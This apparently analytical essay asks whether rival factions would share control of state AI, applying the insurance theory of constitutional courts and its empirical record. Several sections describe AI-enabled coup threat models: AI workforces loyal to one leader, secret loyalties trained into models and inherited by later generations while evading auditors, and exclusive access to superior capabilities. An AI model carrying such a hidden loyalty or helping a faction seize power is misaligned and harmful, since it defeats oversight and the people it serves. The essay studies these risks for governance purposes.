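# Uncertainty about future power as a reason for rival elites to share control of state AI

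## The factions, the AI systems and what is at stake

Governments have begun to give AI systems work that soldiers, police officers, analysts and clerks used to do, and somebody has to decide whose orders those systems will follow. In a hypothetical state, three groups share power uneasily: an ageing president and his circle, the army command, and the interior ministry, which runs the police and domestic intelligence service. The state is about to buy AI systems to fly its drones, sort its surveillance data and direct its patrols, and the contract must state who commands them. The president's circle wants his orders to come first. The generals want the general staff to command the drones, and the minister wants the ministry to command the patrols. An adviser instead proposes a council on which all three groups would agree rules for what the systems may do. The systems would refuse an order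 from any one member that broke those rules.

In ten years the president will probably have died or retired. His successor may come from his own circle, the army, the ministry, or a party that is not at the meeting. Each group would gain a lot if the AI systems obeyed it alone, and would be in serious trouble if they obeyed one of the others. The question is whether, and under what conditions, not knowing who will lead is enough to make all three accept the council.

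### What counts as shared control

A *faction* is a group within a state's elite that competes with others for control of the state. The president's circle, the army command and the interior ministry are factions, and a political party or the leadership of a company that builds the AI systems can be one too. *State AI* means the AI systems that do the work of government, above all in the military, the police, intelligence and administration. *Shared control* is an arrangement in which state AI follows agreed rules and the decisions of a collective body, and refuses any single faction's orders that break those rules or decisions. The adviser's council is an example. *Capture* happens when one faction makes state AI obey it alone, openly or in secret. The clause that the president's people want would be open capture. If a contractor secretly trained the patrol systems to favour the minister,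 that would be secret capture.

Shared control could consist of ordinary approval procedures. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state, recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. But sharing control does not guarantee protection for people outside the factions. Three factions could share a surveillance system fairly among themselves and use it against everyone else.

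AI that obeys whoever holds office gives the current officeholder full control of the systems, which they can use to decide who comes next. This arrangement looks neutral because the systems would serve each president in turn, so it is easy to confuse with shared control. Forethought describes how a state might drift into it. In its scenario, tension with a rival power is rising, and the head of state insists that a commander-in-chief must be obeyed. Developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

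A test of legitimacy therefore has to cover more than whether someone holds office. Anthropic attempted such a test in a document it published in January 2026 on how its Claude models should behave. It wants Claude to consider three criteria, all of which a sitting president can fail: whether someone is gaining or using power by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts, the press or other oversight can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

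AI that merely follows the law comes closer, and some version of it would probably form part of any shared control. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) describes a proposal called law-following AI, under which developers would train government systems to follow the law and not just instructions. Open details include which laws would count and how a system should judge whether an action is likely to break one. Current contracts require less. The War Department, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, has agreements with AI companies for "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Such wording limits what the customer may do but does not by itself make a system refuse anything.

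A more serious problem is that factions also fight over the law. Suppose the president's circle pushes an emergency act through parliament that puts the police under his office. An AI system that only follows the law would then obey him, while one under the council would keep to the agreed rules until the council changed them. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may also disagree about what is legal, as Forethought notes, and some preparations for a coup may break no law. Someone has to decide such cases, and under shared control no single faction commands the body that does.

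### Why rulers have needed other people

Until now, a faction that wanted to capture a state has had to persuade people rather than machines. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so even a dictator depends on the cooperation of others. Anthropic calls these people the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has required. The need for them is a check on such seizures, which fail when enough people refuse to cooperate.

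In a recent case, several South Korean military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. That can't be tested, so the claim can't be much stronger than "probably", but it is clear how refusal could have had that effect. Officials can also resist more quietly, by carrying out an order so slowly that it achieves nothing.

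People's expectations of one another also help prevent coups. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A colonel who doubts that other regiments will join a coup has a good reason not to attempt one. In the three-faction state, such doubts protect the factions from one another. The president may want to have the interior minister arrested, but the police may hesitate, the army may object, and someone in the president's own office may warn the minister first.

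AI could take this protection away in stages. A ruler first replaces some of the people who might refuse orders with AI systems that will obey. Strikes and civil disobedience then lose much of their force, because AI can do the strikers' work. After that, the ruler can replace his own supporters, including his closest allies, so even members of the winning faction are at risk. He would not have to automate the whole army first. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

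Putting AI into government does not automatically lead to any of this. Forethought expects real pressure to make military and government systems follow the law and ethical norms, and does not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default. But it worries that leaders have their own reasons to push for loyal systems, that correct behaviour is hard to specify for ambiguous cases, and that a war or another emergency would cut short the scrutiny of these systems.

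Designers could also try to build the old check into the new systems. Anthropic asks Claude to regard itself as one of the many hands and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even when the request comes from Anthropic. It is unclear whether armed forces would buy a weapon that can refuse orders. People may also be reluctant to trust AI to judge whether an order is lawful, particularly when a commander insists that it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recalls that the world needed human control over nuclear weapons to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience by the people who remain in the chain of command.

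### Three risk factors for capture

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which advanced AI would make coups easier, and each gives the factions something different to fear.

The most visible danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. The president's clause would create it directly, with no need for hacking or deception. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and officials resign, and the president replaces the officials with AI systems. The other factions can at least read the clause in advance and fight over it.

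They may not see a *secret loyalty*, which is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution. According to Forethought, the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He would replace human engineers with AI systems that obey him and tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would build its successors the same way, and some of those successors would eventually help design military systems. An army that carefully tested its drones on delivery would be testing them several generations after the loyalty was introduced.

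In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download), and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. This is far from a drone fleet waiting for a signal, but it shows that a widely used system can lean towards one person.

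The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which a group could exploit without any initial foothold in the state's systems. If one small group had AI far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, it could break into the council's drones or secretly build its own weapons. Access could narrow as fewer companies can afford to compete and as each company lets fewer people use its strongest models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They warn that power could build up undetected inside these companies. For the three factions, a fair rule about who commands the drones therefore protects nobody if the supplier's chief executive, or a general with special clearance, has something that can defeat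 the drones.

These factors also reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access to the best models can use them to hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. Secretly loyal advisers can give everyone but the leader slightly worse advice.

Those who lose power in an ordinary coup can attempt another, and a party that loses an election can win the next one. Forethought suggests that a ruler with loyal AI might stay in power indefinitely. This is a conjecture about technology nobody has built, and such a regime could still lose a war or mishandle its own systems. But if it is even roughly right, an interior minister who loses the contest for control of state AI would have no later chance to win it, and neither would his ministry.

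### What governments use frontier AI for in 2026

The Forethought report, published in April 2025, concerns AI much more advanced than any that existed then. Such systems would surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. In 2026, governments use frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) mainly to assist human staff, not replace them. Most of the detailed public evidence on this comes from the United States.

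The largest deployments are office tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*, described a September expansion of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Hale (2026) found in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that staff have used the platform to write reports to Congress. One AI agent built alongside soldiers cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Outside the military, US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of all kinds of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress.

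Other uses involve military force more directly. The Pentagon is putting AI models on its classified networks to combine data and support decisions in military operations, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). Anthropic had refused unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Even so, Forethought notes that Claude reportedly played some part in the US raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran.

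The GAO has also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

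In all these cases, people could still refuse, leak or stall, so the check that the factions rely on is largely in place. The rules on whom the systems obey look weaker. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI rest on a memo. A department directive governs autonomous weapons, and Forethought warns that the department could rescind it at any point. If one office can cancel a rule, whoever holds that office ultimately controls the systems.

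Two older bodies of theory suggest why the president's circle, the generals and the minister might still agree to limits on their own power. According to the insurance theory of constitutional courts, politicians create independent courts to protect themselves in case they lose power. In theories of bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, or behind its partial real-world version, the veil of uncertainty, people who cannot tell how lasting rules will affect them have reason to choose rules they could accept in any position.

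## The insurance theory of constitutional courts

Judges on a constitutional court can cancel laws and official acts that conflict with the constitution, a power known as judicial review. Politicians keep giving judges this power. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, counted 66 systems of judicial review that countries had adopted or revived since 1980. Why would politicians who hold power, or have a good chance of winning it, set up a body that can overrule them?

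Ginsburg doubts that a constitution is in practice a contract between citizens and politicians, with a court to make the politicians keep to it. Politicians write the text, and citizens are too numerous and too disorganised to supervise the drafting. If the drafters look after themselves when they can, they must expect to gain something from the court.

In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) ask why politicians treat judges differently from bureaucrats. Politicians rely on bureaucrats to carry out their policies, so they watch them and discipline those who depart from them. Judges also carry out the work of government, yet in some countries politicians leave them alone even when they block policies that voters asked for. In an early draft, *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that even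 a public-spirited politician would dislike a court that could stop policies he believed to be good.

The draft also describes why a ruling party might be tempted to fake judicial independence. The party would do best with judges who had a reputation for independence but quietly obeyed it, because people would trust the government's promises and the government could still get its way. The interior minister in the three-faction state might likewise want a council whose rules everyone believes in, while he secretly controls the patrol systems.

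### Courts that make bargains last

Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, explain judicial independence by what politicians can gain from it today. Suppose a farmers' union offers a party money and votes in return for a subsidy of 10 million a year. If the union expects pliable judges to gut the law after two years, the subsidy is worth about 20 million to it. If independent judges will enforce the original deal for ten years, it is worth closer to 100 million, and the party can ask for more. Politicians therefore protect the judges because they can get more money and votes for laws that last. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that a government may also borrow more cheaply if lenders know that independent judges will hold it to its promises.

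The obvious objection is that the next parliament can repeal the subsidy. It also sets the judges' salaries and the courts' budget, so it has more influence over the judges than the parliament that made the deal does. Ginsburg concludes that the argument works for a parliament that wants to stop civil servants from ignoring a law, but that courts alone can't stop a later parliament from changing it. The argument also depends on judges reading a law as the parliament that passed it meant it, but Ramseyer and Rasmusen report that empirical studies tend not to find them doing so.

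### Courts that protect the losers

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, explains judicial independence by what politicians expect from future elections. A majority that controls the judges can do more while it governs. But if it loses, its opponents gain control of the judges and can use them against it in the same way. Politicians therefore have a reason to want independent courts if they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them.

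In Ginsburg's summary of the insurance argument, politicians want independent courts when they are likely to lose power. For Ramseyer and Rasmusen, a party need only expect to be out of power sometimes. Rival factions can meet this weaker condition more easily, since the generals could think themselves favourites and still expect to be out of power at some point.

A party that expects to keep winning elections has little reason to make judges independent. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think Japan's Liberal Democrats were in this position for most of the period from 1955 to 1993. A ruler who intends to hold no more elections also has little reason to make judges independent. If loyal AI could keep a ruler in power indefinitely, he would be in much the same position, because he would have no later contest to fear.

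Ginsburg applied this reasoning to politicians' decision to create a constitutional court, and developed it the following year in a book on South Korea, Mongolia and Taiwan. He describes a two-stage game in which the designers first agree on institutions and then compete in an election whose result depends partly on chance. Designers who end up in government will find the court a nuisance, but those who end up in opposition can use it to challenge the government's actions. Since nobody knows the election result when they draft the rules, the court works as insurance for whoever loses.

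He thinks the objection about repeal has less force here, because constitutions are hard to amend and a government suffers politically for manipulating a constitutional court. This depends on the country, though. Amending the constitution is much easier for a party with enough seats to do it alone.

Insurance can also make an agreement possible. A merchant who can insure his cargo will sign contracts that would otherwise be too risky, and Ginsburg argues that parties will likewise sign a constitution they might have rejected if losing the first election meant losing everything. The army command might refuse to let the state buy patrol systems if it thought the interior minister could turn them on its officers, but a credible council could persuade it to agree. A court with a handful of judges also costs much less to run than a second chamber of parliament, which could protect minorities in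 a similar way.

### Ginsburg's inequality

Ginsburg states the designers' choice as an inequality, in words. In symbols, they adopt judicial review if and only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that they lose power, *L* is the average cost to them of losing it, and *C* is the cost of living with the court. He calls *C* an agency cost, because judges are agents who may not do what the founders wanted.

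Suppose that a party would lose 100 units of value if it lost power and 20 if it accepted a court. At a 10% chance of losing power, its expected loss is 10, so it does better without a court. At a 30% chance, the expected loss is 30, so it wants one. The party is indifferent at 20%. If it would lose 400 units with power instead of 100, it would want a court as soon as its chance of losing power passed 5%.

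*C* depends partly on who the judges are. The more loyal the founders expect the judges to be, the less they fear the court and the more willing they are to create it. So each founder has reason to want both judicial review and his own people on the bench. The three factions would probably quarrel in the same way over who writes the council's rules and who tests the systems for compliance.

The inequality also assumes that a court could prevent all of *L*. Ginsburg says that no protection is complete, and that a court with few drawbacks can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. To allow for this, we can multiply *L* by the share of the loss that the court would prevent. If it would prevent half, the party in the example would want it only if its chance of losing exceeded 40%. A faction that doubts the council's power to stop a determined president must therefore be much more worried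 about losing before it will agree to a council.

Ginsburg says that his theory does not require politicians to be risk-averse. People who buy fire insurance are, which is why they usually accept paying more than they can expect to get back. He compares one certain year in government with a one-in-four chance of four years. Both average one year, so a risk-averse party takes the certain year and a risk-neutral party has no preference. But a risk-neutral party that faces the gamble will still value a court, because it has a three-in-four chance of ending up in opposition.

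This is convincing for an underdog. A favourite with an 80% chance of winning has a *p* of only 0.2, and if it is neutral about risk it will want a court only when losing would do it more than five times as much harm as the court would. If it dislikes risk, a smaller ratio would be enough. Ginsburg also calls strong judicial review a minimax strategy, meaning one that limits the worst possible outcome. This fits poorly with his inequality, because a strict minimax player ignores probabilities and would want the court however unlikely defeat was.

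### Insurance against pre-commitment

In Landes and Posner's account, politicians constrain themselves so that others will trust them, which is known as *pre-commitment*. Ginsburg's politicians want to constrain a future government that they may not control. Either motive can produce an independent court, so we can't infer the motive from the court's existence.

He separates the two theories by asking what happens when one party is much larger than the rest. If courts exist for pre-commitment, a larger dominant party should lead to a stronger court, because the small parties fear that it will win the election and mistreat them, so they demand a guarantee before they agree to the constitution. If courts exist for insurance, a larger dominant party should lead to a weaker court, because that party expects to govern and wants as much freedom as it can get. His own test on 18 countries favoured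 the insurance theory. He adds that this theory explains why judicial review spread along with democracy, since elections make politicians unsure of keeping power.

The two predictions seem to differ mainly over whose wishes count. Small parties may strongly want a guarantee, but this matters only if the big party needs their votes to pass the constitution. Suppose the army is by far the strongest of the three factions. It has little use for the council as insurance, while the minister and the president's circle are desperate for it. If the army can buy and run the drones without them, it will probably refuse. If it needs the ministry's surveillance data or the president's signature on the budget, it may have to accept the council to get their cooperation, even though it expects to win.

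### Probability, severity and premium

After Ginsburg, most researchers used the competitiveness of elections to measure how much politicians wanted an independent court. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, object that competitiveness reflects only the probability of losing power. Politicians should also care about how bad the loss would be (its severity) and what they give up by having the court while they govern (the premium). The *demand for insurance* is the probability multiplied by the severity, weighed against the premium.

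The last two quantities were already in Ginsburg's inequality, as *L* and *C*. The complaint is that researchers tested the theory as if both were constant. Epperly and Zeng use footballers to show why they vary. Players in top and minor leagues run a similar risk of a career-ending injury, but the stars buy expensive insurance because they have huge future earnings to lose. Similarly, leaders in two countries may have the same chance of defeat, but one may retire to write his memoirs while the other may go to prison. By 1970 more than 60% of Venezuela's post-war leaders had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office, while none of India's had.

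Another of their examples fits the inequality less well. People on the lower Mississippi buy flood insurance, but few people on the Pacific Northwest coast insure against earthquakes, although a full rupture of the fault there would be the worst natural disaster in North American history. Epperly and Zeng explain that people think the earthquake too improbable to bother with. Multiplying probability by loss wouldn't predict this, since a tiny probability times an enormous loss can still be large. If politicians think like these homeowners, a faction that feels safe may turn down protection that requires only small concessions, even against its own destruction. The prospect of permanent defeat by a rival's AI might then influence factions less than the inequality implies.

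The premium is the hardest of the three to measure, and Epperly and Zeng treat it as constant in their own work, though they give reasons to think it varies. Governments sometimes welcome an unfavourable ruling because it lets them drop an unpopular policy and blame the judges, which lowers the premium. A bench full of judges from the opposing camp raises it, and may also protect one side's politicians better than the other's.

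They suggest that the theory's prediction could reverse in the extreme case. If each side thinks that its survival is at stake and that the court has already joined the enemy, the court's independence is a threat, and greater fear of losing would make politicians more eager to destroy the court. The same could happen to the council if the president's circle came to believe its technical staff worked for the generals.

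How dangerous it is to lose power also changes what the theory implies for countries without fair elections. In 2002 Ginsburg wrote that "autocrats have no need for judicial review." Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that political competition matters far more for courts in autocracies, because losing power is much more dangerous there. Davis (2025), in *The 'Case' for Independent Courts*, likewise argues that autocrats are more willing to tolerate independent courts when they see a higher risk of losing office, because the courts are a safeguard against reprisals. An autocrat may be less likely than a prime minister to lose power in any given year, but he has more to fear if he does. This matters for the three factions because they cannot count on an orderly election to settle the succession.

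### Power, policy and personal cover

Politicians can lose several things when they lose office, and a court that protects one of these things may do little to protect another. Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish insurance for politicians' power, for their policies and for the politicians personally.

A party wants power insurance because one defeat might shut it out of office for good. *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime* quotes Dixon and Ginsburg's definition, under which this insurance can include constitutional guarantees of fair electoral competition and of some minimum access to office. It can also protect a sitting leader. After Indonesia's People's Consultative Assembly removed President Abdurrahman Wahid in 2001, the party of his successor, Megawati Soekarnoputri, feared that she could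 be removed the same way. *Refining Political Insurance* (Dramanda 2025) describes how the party pushed for a rule that a president could lose office only for breaking the law, with a new constitutional court to judge the accusation. Megawati's party had just come to power, whereas the theory usually concerns an old elite on its way out.

Policy cover protects what a government has done. For example, a government that has sold off state companies might write a right to property into the constitution and rely on the court to stop its successors from seizing the companies back. How much a government wants this protection depends on who is likely to succeed it. Epperly and Zeng note that a centre-right government's policies are in less danger from a centrist coalition than from a united left.

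Personal insurance protects former leaders from being imprisoned or killed. Courts can provide it by refusing to convict on trumped-up charges, and Epperly's *The Provision of Insurance?* (2013) examines whether they do. Epperly and Zeng regard this protection as the minimum that political insurance can offer, since judges who can't keep a former president out of jail are unlikely to protect his policies.

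A leader who fears prison after losing power may be safer with independent judges than with friends on the courts, because friendly judges often side with whoever is in charge. When power changes hands, the new ruler replaces some of them, and others change sides to keep their jobs. Judges who were independent before the change tend to remain so afterwards, and an attack on them may bring protesters into the streets.

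State AI that obeys whoever holds office has the same drawback for a president as obedient judges, because it will obey a rival who replaces him. An AI system secretly loyal to him personally might continue to serve him after he left office, since it would have no career to protect, unless the new government found and removed the loyalty. Politicians accept independent judges partly because they can't get judges who will stay loyal to them after a defeat. A faction that thinks it can get such loyalty from an AI system has less reason to seek insurance against losing power.

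### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, is one feature of ordinary insurance that carries over to courts reasonably well. Ginsburg suggests that party members might campaign less hard if they know that a court will soften the consequences of defeat. More worryingly, a minister might abuse his office more freely if he expects the court to protect him personally afterwards. Whether it does depends on the judges, since an independent court may block a politicised prosecution but still convict a minister who stole public money.

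The insurance also covers only politicians who lose power by legal means. Epperly and Zeng exclude removal by force from their account because law offers little protection against people who are already breaking it. A judge could do little for a general who fears that the minister's patrols will arrest him in a coup. He would need the AI systems themselves to refuse the order. A council whose rules are built into state AI could therefore protect him better than a court could, provided the rules work and nobody has tampered with them.

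A government that buys political insurance can also reduce its risk of losing power, much as a homeowner can reduce the risk of fire by installing sprinklers. Sprinklers harm nobody, but a government can lower its risk by closing newspapers and jailing its opponents as well as by improving its record in office. Ginsburg acknowledges that the designers' choices affect their electoral chances, but his inequality treats *p*, the probability of losing, as fixed. A faction that might capture state AI would be attracted largely because capture would reduce *p*, perhaps to almost zero.

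The most serious difference is that no outside party enforces the arrangement. A fire insurer is a separate company with its own money, and if it refuses to pay, the customer can sue it in a court that neither of them controls. A constitutional court depends on the government of the day for its budget and for the police who carry out its rulings, and that government is what the losers need protection from.

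Ginsburg concedes that courts can be ineffectual, just as insurers can go bankrupt. A captured court can be worse than an ineffectual one, because it can help remove the protections it was meant to enforce. Verdugo (2019) argues in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance* that Bolivia's 2009 constitution contained political insurance and that the government of Evo Morales removed it with the constitutional court's help. He concludes that negotiating the insurance is only the first step, and that the challenge is then to keep it in place. If no outside party enforces the insurance, its survival depends largely on whether the winner of the last contest for power still has reasons not to interfere with the court.

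## What the record of courts shows

Insurance theory is better at explaining how politicians design courts than how they treat them afterwards. Politicians who expect to lose power often create stronger courts. But in some countries, governments that feared defeat put more pressure on judges. The three factions should worry about this, because their state probably has more in common with those countries than with France or Germany.

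### Eighteen courts after communism

Ginsburg tested the theory on 18 formerly communist countries, nearly all of which adopted constitutions between 1991 and 1997. For each country he measured the gap in seat share between the largest and second-largest parties or blocs in parliament. The theory predicts a weaker court where that gap is bigger. He looked at three features he thought made a court stronger: more judges, longer terms, and access for ordinary citizens or lower courts as well as political bodies.

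He then used regression, which fits a straight line through the data, to estimate how much each feature changes as the largest party's lead grows from 0% to 100% of the seats. He also combined the features into an index.

| Feature of the court | Coefficient | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | −10.2 | −2.30 |
| Length of term (years) | −3.05 | −1.22 |
| Access (0 or 1) | −0.71 | −1.03 |
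| Index of all three | −6.49 | −2.47 |

Ginsburg's article gives the coefficient for judges as −0.10, apparently per percentage point of lead. His country data give about −10.2 on the scale used in the other rows. Both figures mean that a court has roughly one fewer judge for every ten points of lead.

All four coefficients are negative, as the theory predicts. With only 18 countries, though, a t-statistic must be below about −2.1 to pass the usual 95% test, and only the number of judges and the index pass it. Ginsburg counts judges on the grounds that larger groups tend to make better decisions. Decision quality has little to do with independence, and a president who wants an obedient court can get one by adding judges of his own.

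The regressions also don't control for other explanations, such as a country's population or legal traditions, and the largest party's lead can be a poor guide to who held power. Hungary let anyone petition its court, including foreigners, while Bulgaria let only political bodies bring cases. Ginsburg attributes this difference to the strength of Bulgaria's communists when the country wrote its constitution. Yet the largest party's lead was almost the same in both countries, at 18 points in Hungary and 17 in Bulgaria. In Belarus the lead was only 3 points, but within a few years President Alexander Lukashenko was ruling more or less alone.

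The timing of the data is also a problem. The theory is about who expected to win, but Ginsburg usually had to use the results of the first election after the new constitution, because most of the old parliaments had only one party.

### Confident and nervous founders

France offers a cleaner comparison, because the same institution changed under leaders with different prospects. Charles de Gaulle was confident of winning elections and designed the 1958 constitution around his own popularity. The constitution created a Constitutional Council that could review a law only before it took effect, and only at the request of a few state authorities, not citizens or the parliamentary opposition. Ginsburg argues that this arrangement checked parliament but left the government free of constitutional scrutiny once a law was in force.

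In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who led a small party in a coalition, let minority groups in parliament refer laws to France's Constitutional Council, and they did so often. According to a count that Ginsburg cites, the Council found 52.1% of the laws referred to it between 1981 and 1992 wholly or partly unconstitutional. The access Giscard had created became useful to his allies soon after he lost the presidency in 1981.

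De Gaulle's version suggests that even a dominant leader may welcome a court that mainly constrains somebody else. An army command that was sure of its position might support a council that reviewed the ministry's patrols but had no say over drones.

Italian parties changed their views on a constitutional court as they gained or lost power. *Bargaining Constitutional Design in Italy* (2010) argues that the Christian Democrats supported the court as insurance while the country was writing its post-war constitution, then delayed it once they were in government. The constitution took effect in 1948, but the court did not start work until 1956. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court as contrary to popular sovereignty, but championed it once they were in opposition.

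Insurance theory explains most of this, but not why the left opposed the court at the start, even though it couldn't have been sure of winning. Ideology seems to have mattered more than self-interest at that point. The Christian Democrats' delay is also a warning for anyone who negotiates a council before a succession, because the winner may be able to avoid setting it up instead of having to abolish it.

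### Uncertainty or decline

*Towards Juristocracy* (2004), by the legal scholar Ran Hirschl, compares Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa to explain why elites empower courts. In Dramanda's summary, Hirschl argues that a ruling elite strengthens the courts when it sees its own influence fading. The elite writes its values and policies into the constitution and relies on the court to guard them. Hirschl doubts that such a court will be neutral, because judges tend to share the ideology of the people who appointed them and the court still depends on politicians.

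Ginsburg and Hirschl both use Israel as evidence. A secular elite of European Jewish origin dominated Israeli politics for decades without a written constitution. After an opposition victory in the late 1970s, the two main parties began to alternate in power. In 1992, as an ultra-Orthodox party gained support and large numbers of immigrants arrived from the former Soviet Union, secular politicians passed two basic laws that protected civil rights and let the Supreme Court strike down legislation. Ginsburg interprets this as insurance against an unpredictable future, and Hirschl as an elite protecting its position while it still had the votes.

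Whether Ginsburg or Hirschl is right matters a great deal for the three factions. In Ginsburg's inequality, a higher chance of losing always gives a faction more reason to want a court, so a faction that is certain to lose should want one most. Uncertainty is needed to bring in the other side, because a faction that knows it will win has little reason to accept limits. If Hirschl is right about Israel, the case shows that a declining elite will try to keep some influence through sympathetic judges, but not that rivals will agree to share control because none of them can predict the winner.

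Indonesia doesn't fit either theory neatly. Golkar, the party of the former dictator Suharto, and the bloc of military and police members in the People's Consultative Assembly were the old elite, and they had the most to fear from democracy. Under both theories, they would be expected to push for a constitutional court, but they resisted it, as did most of the assembly, including the party of Megawati Soekarnoputri, which had won the most seats in the 1999 election. Dramanda argues that opinion changed only after President Wahid's removal made Megawati fear for her own position. On this account, any politician, including one who has just won, may want protection during an unpredictable transition.

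She was only partly protected, because the assembly makes the final decision and can keep a president whom the court has found guilty. Dramanda thinks the court's main function in the procedure is to complicate removal. Parliament has never referred a president to the court, despite several corruption scandals.

Simon Butt, a scholar of Indonesian law, doubts that the court was political insurance. In 465 cases about the 2004 elections, he found no ruling that favoured the politicians who had created it. Dramanda replies that insurance should give the founders an independent referee, not favourable rulings, so the lack of favours supports the insurance theory. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Hirschl's supporters could cite favourable rulings as evidence and Ginsburg's could cite unfavourable ones.

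### Independence in 85 democracies

These cases mostly concern the decision to create a court or extend its powers. Epperly and Zeng instead studied how independent judges were in practice each year. They used more than 2,200 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, and compared each country with itself over time. Unlike Ginsburg's comparison, this removes the influence of country characteristics that don't change.

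Their measure of the demand for insurance multiplies two numbers. The first is an index of political competition, from 0 to 1, based on how much of the legislature the opposition controls and how united it is. The second is 1 plus the share of the country's post-war leaders who suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office. The 1 is added so that a country with no such history still has some demand. If competition is 0.4 in two countries, demand is 0.8 in the one that has punished every former leader and 0.4 in the one that has punished none.

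Higher demand went with more independent courts. The link was strong (p < 0.001) and barely changed when Epperly and Zeng controlled for income per person and the age of the democracy.

This still doesn't show that demand causes independence, because obedient courts may be one reason countries punish their former leaders. Epperly and Zeng therefore used *instrumental variables*, which are outside factors that should affect courts only by changing the demand for insurance. Their main instrument is the value of a country's oil production multiplied by one plus the average share of punished leaders in neighbouring countries. Governments with oil money can spend without raising taxes, which helps them stay in office. Epperly and Zeng included neighbouring countries because they reasoned that leaders notice what happens next door. Another instrument uses foreign aid instead of oil. They then estimated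 the effect of only the part of demand that the instruments predict.

A rise in demand from 0.37 to 0.57, from the bottom quarter of the range to the top quarter, was associated with a large increase in judicial independence, estimated at one standard deviation. Epperly and Zeng compare this increase to the change in several Latin American countries over their whole experience of democracy.

The weak point is the assumption that oil, aid and the history of neighbouring countries affect courts only through the demand for insurance. A government that relies on oil revenue may have less need for the investors and lenders who value independent judges. Aid donors sometimes pay for judicial reform or insist on it. A wave of repression across a region could lead to leaders being punished in neighbouring countries and also weaken courts at home.

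Epperly and Zeng ran a standard check of whether their two instruments give consistent answers. The result (p = 0.08) fell just short of the usual threshold for concluding that something is wrong, and they treat it as reassuring. But both instruments contain the same figure for neighbouring countries, so if that figure is the problem, they could give the same wrong answer.

The measure also has two problems. It counts every imprisonment, fair or unfair, so an independent court that jails a corrupt ex-president raises the measured demand for insurance. And a strong opposition in parliament can block a government's attack on the courts today, as well as threaten to win the next election. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, 2023) gives a related explanation, in which competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, whatever the chance of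 a change of government, and a fragmented legislature makes courts more likely to step in. In explanations like these, judges become independent because politicians are too divided to control them, whether or not anyone wants insurance.

The three factions could end up with a working council for the same reason. Even if they all wanted to take it over, it could survive as long as none of them was strong enough to do so. It would be in danger as soon as one faction became stronger than the others.

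### When competition weakens courts

Popova (2010), in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, argues that the insurance prediction is backwards in countries that hold competitive elections but have not consolidated democracy. A government that might lose power benefits more from an obedient court and cares about the outcome of more cases, while the drawbacks of pressuring judges don't increase. She therefore expects the weakest governments to interfere the most, a pattern she calls *strategic pressure*.

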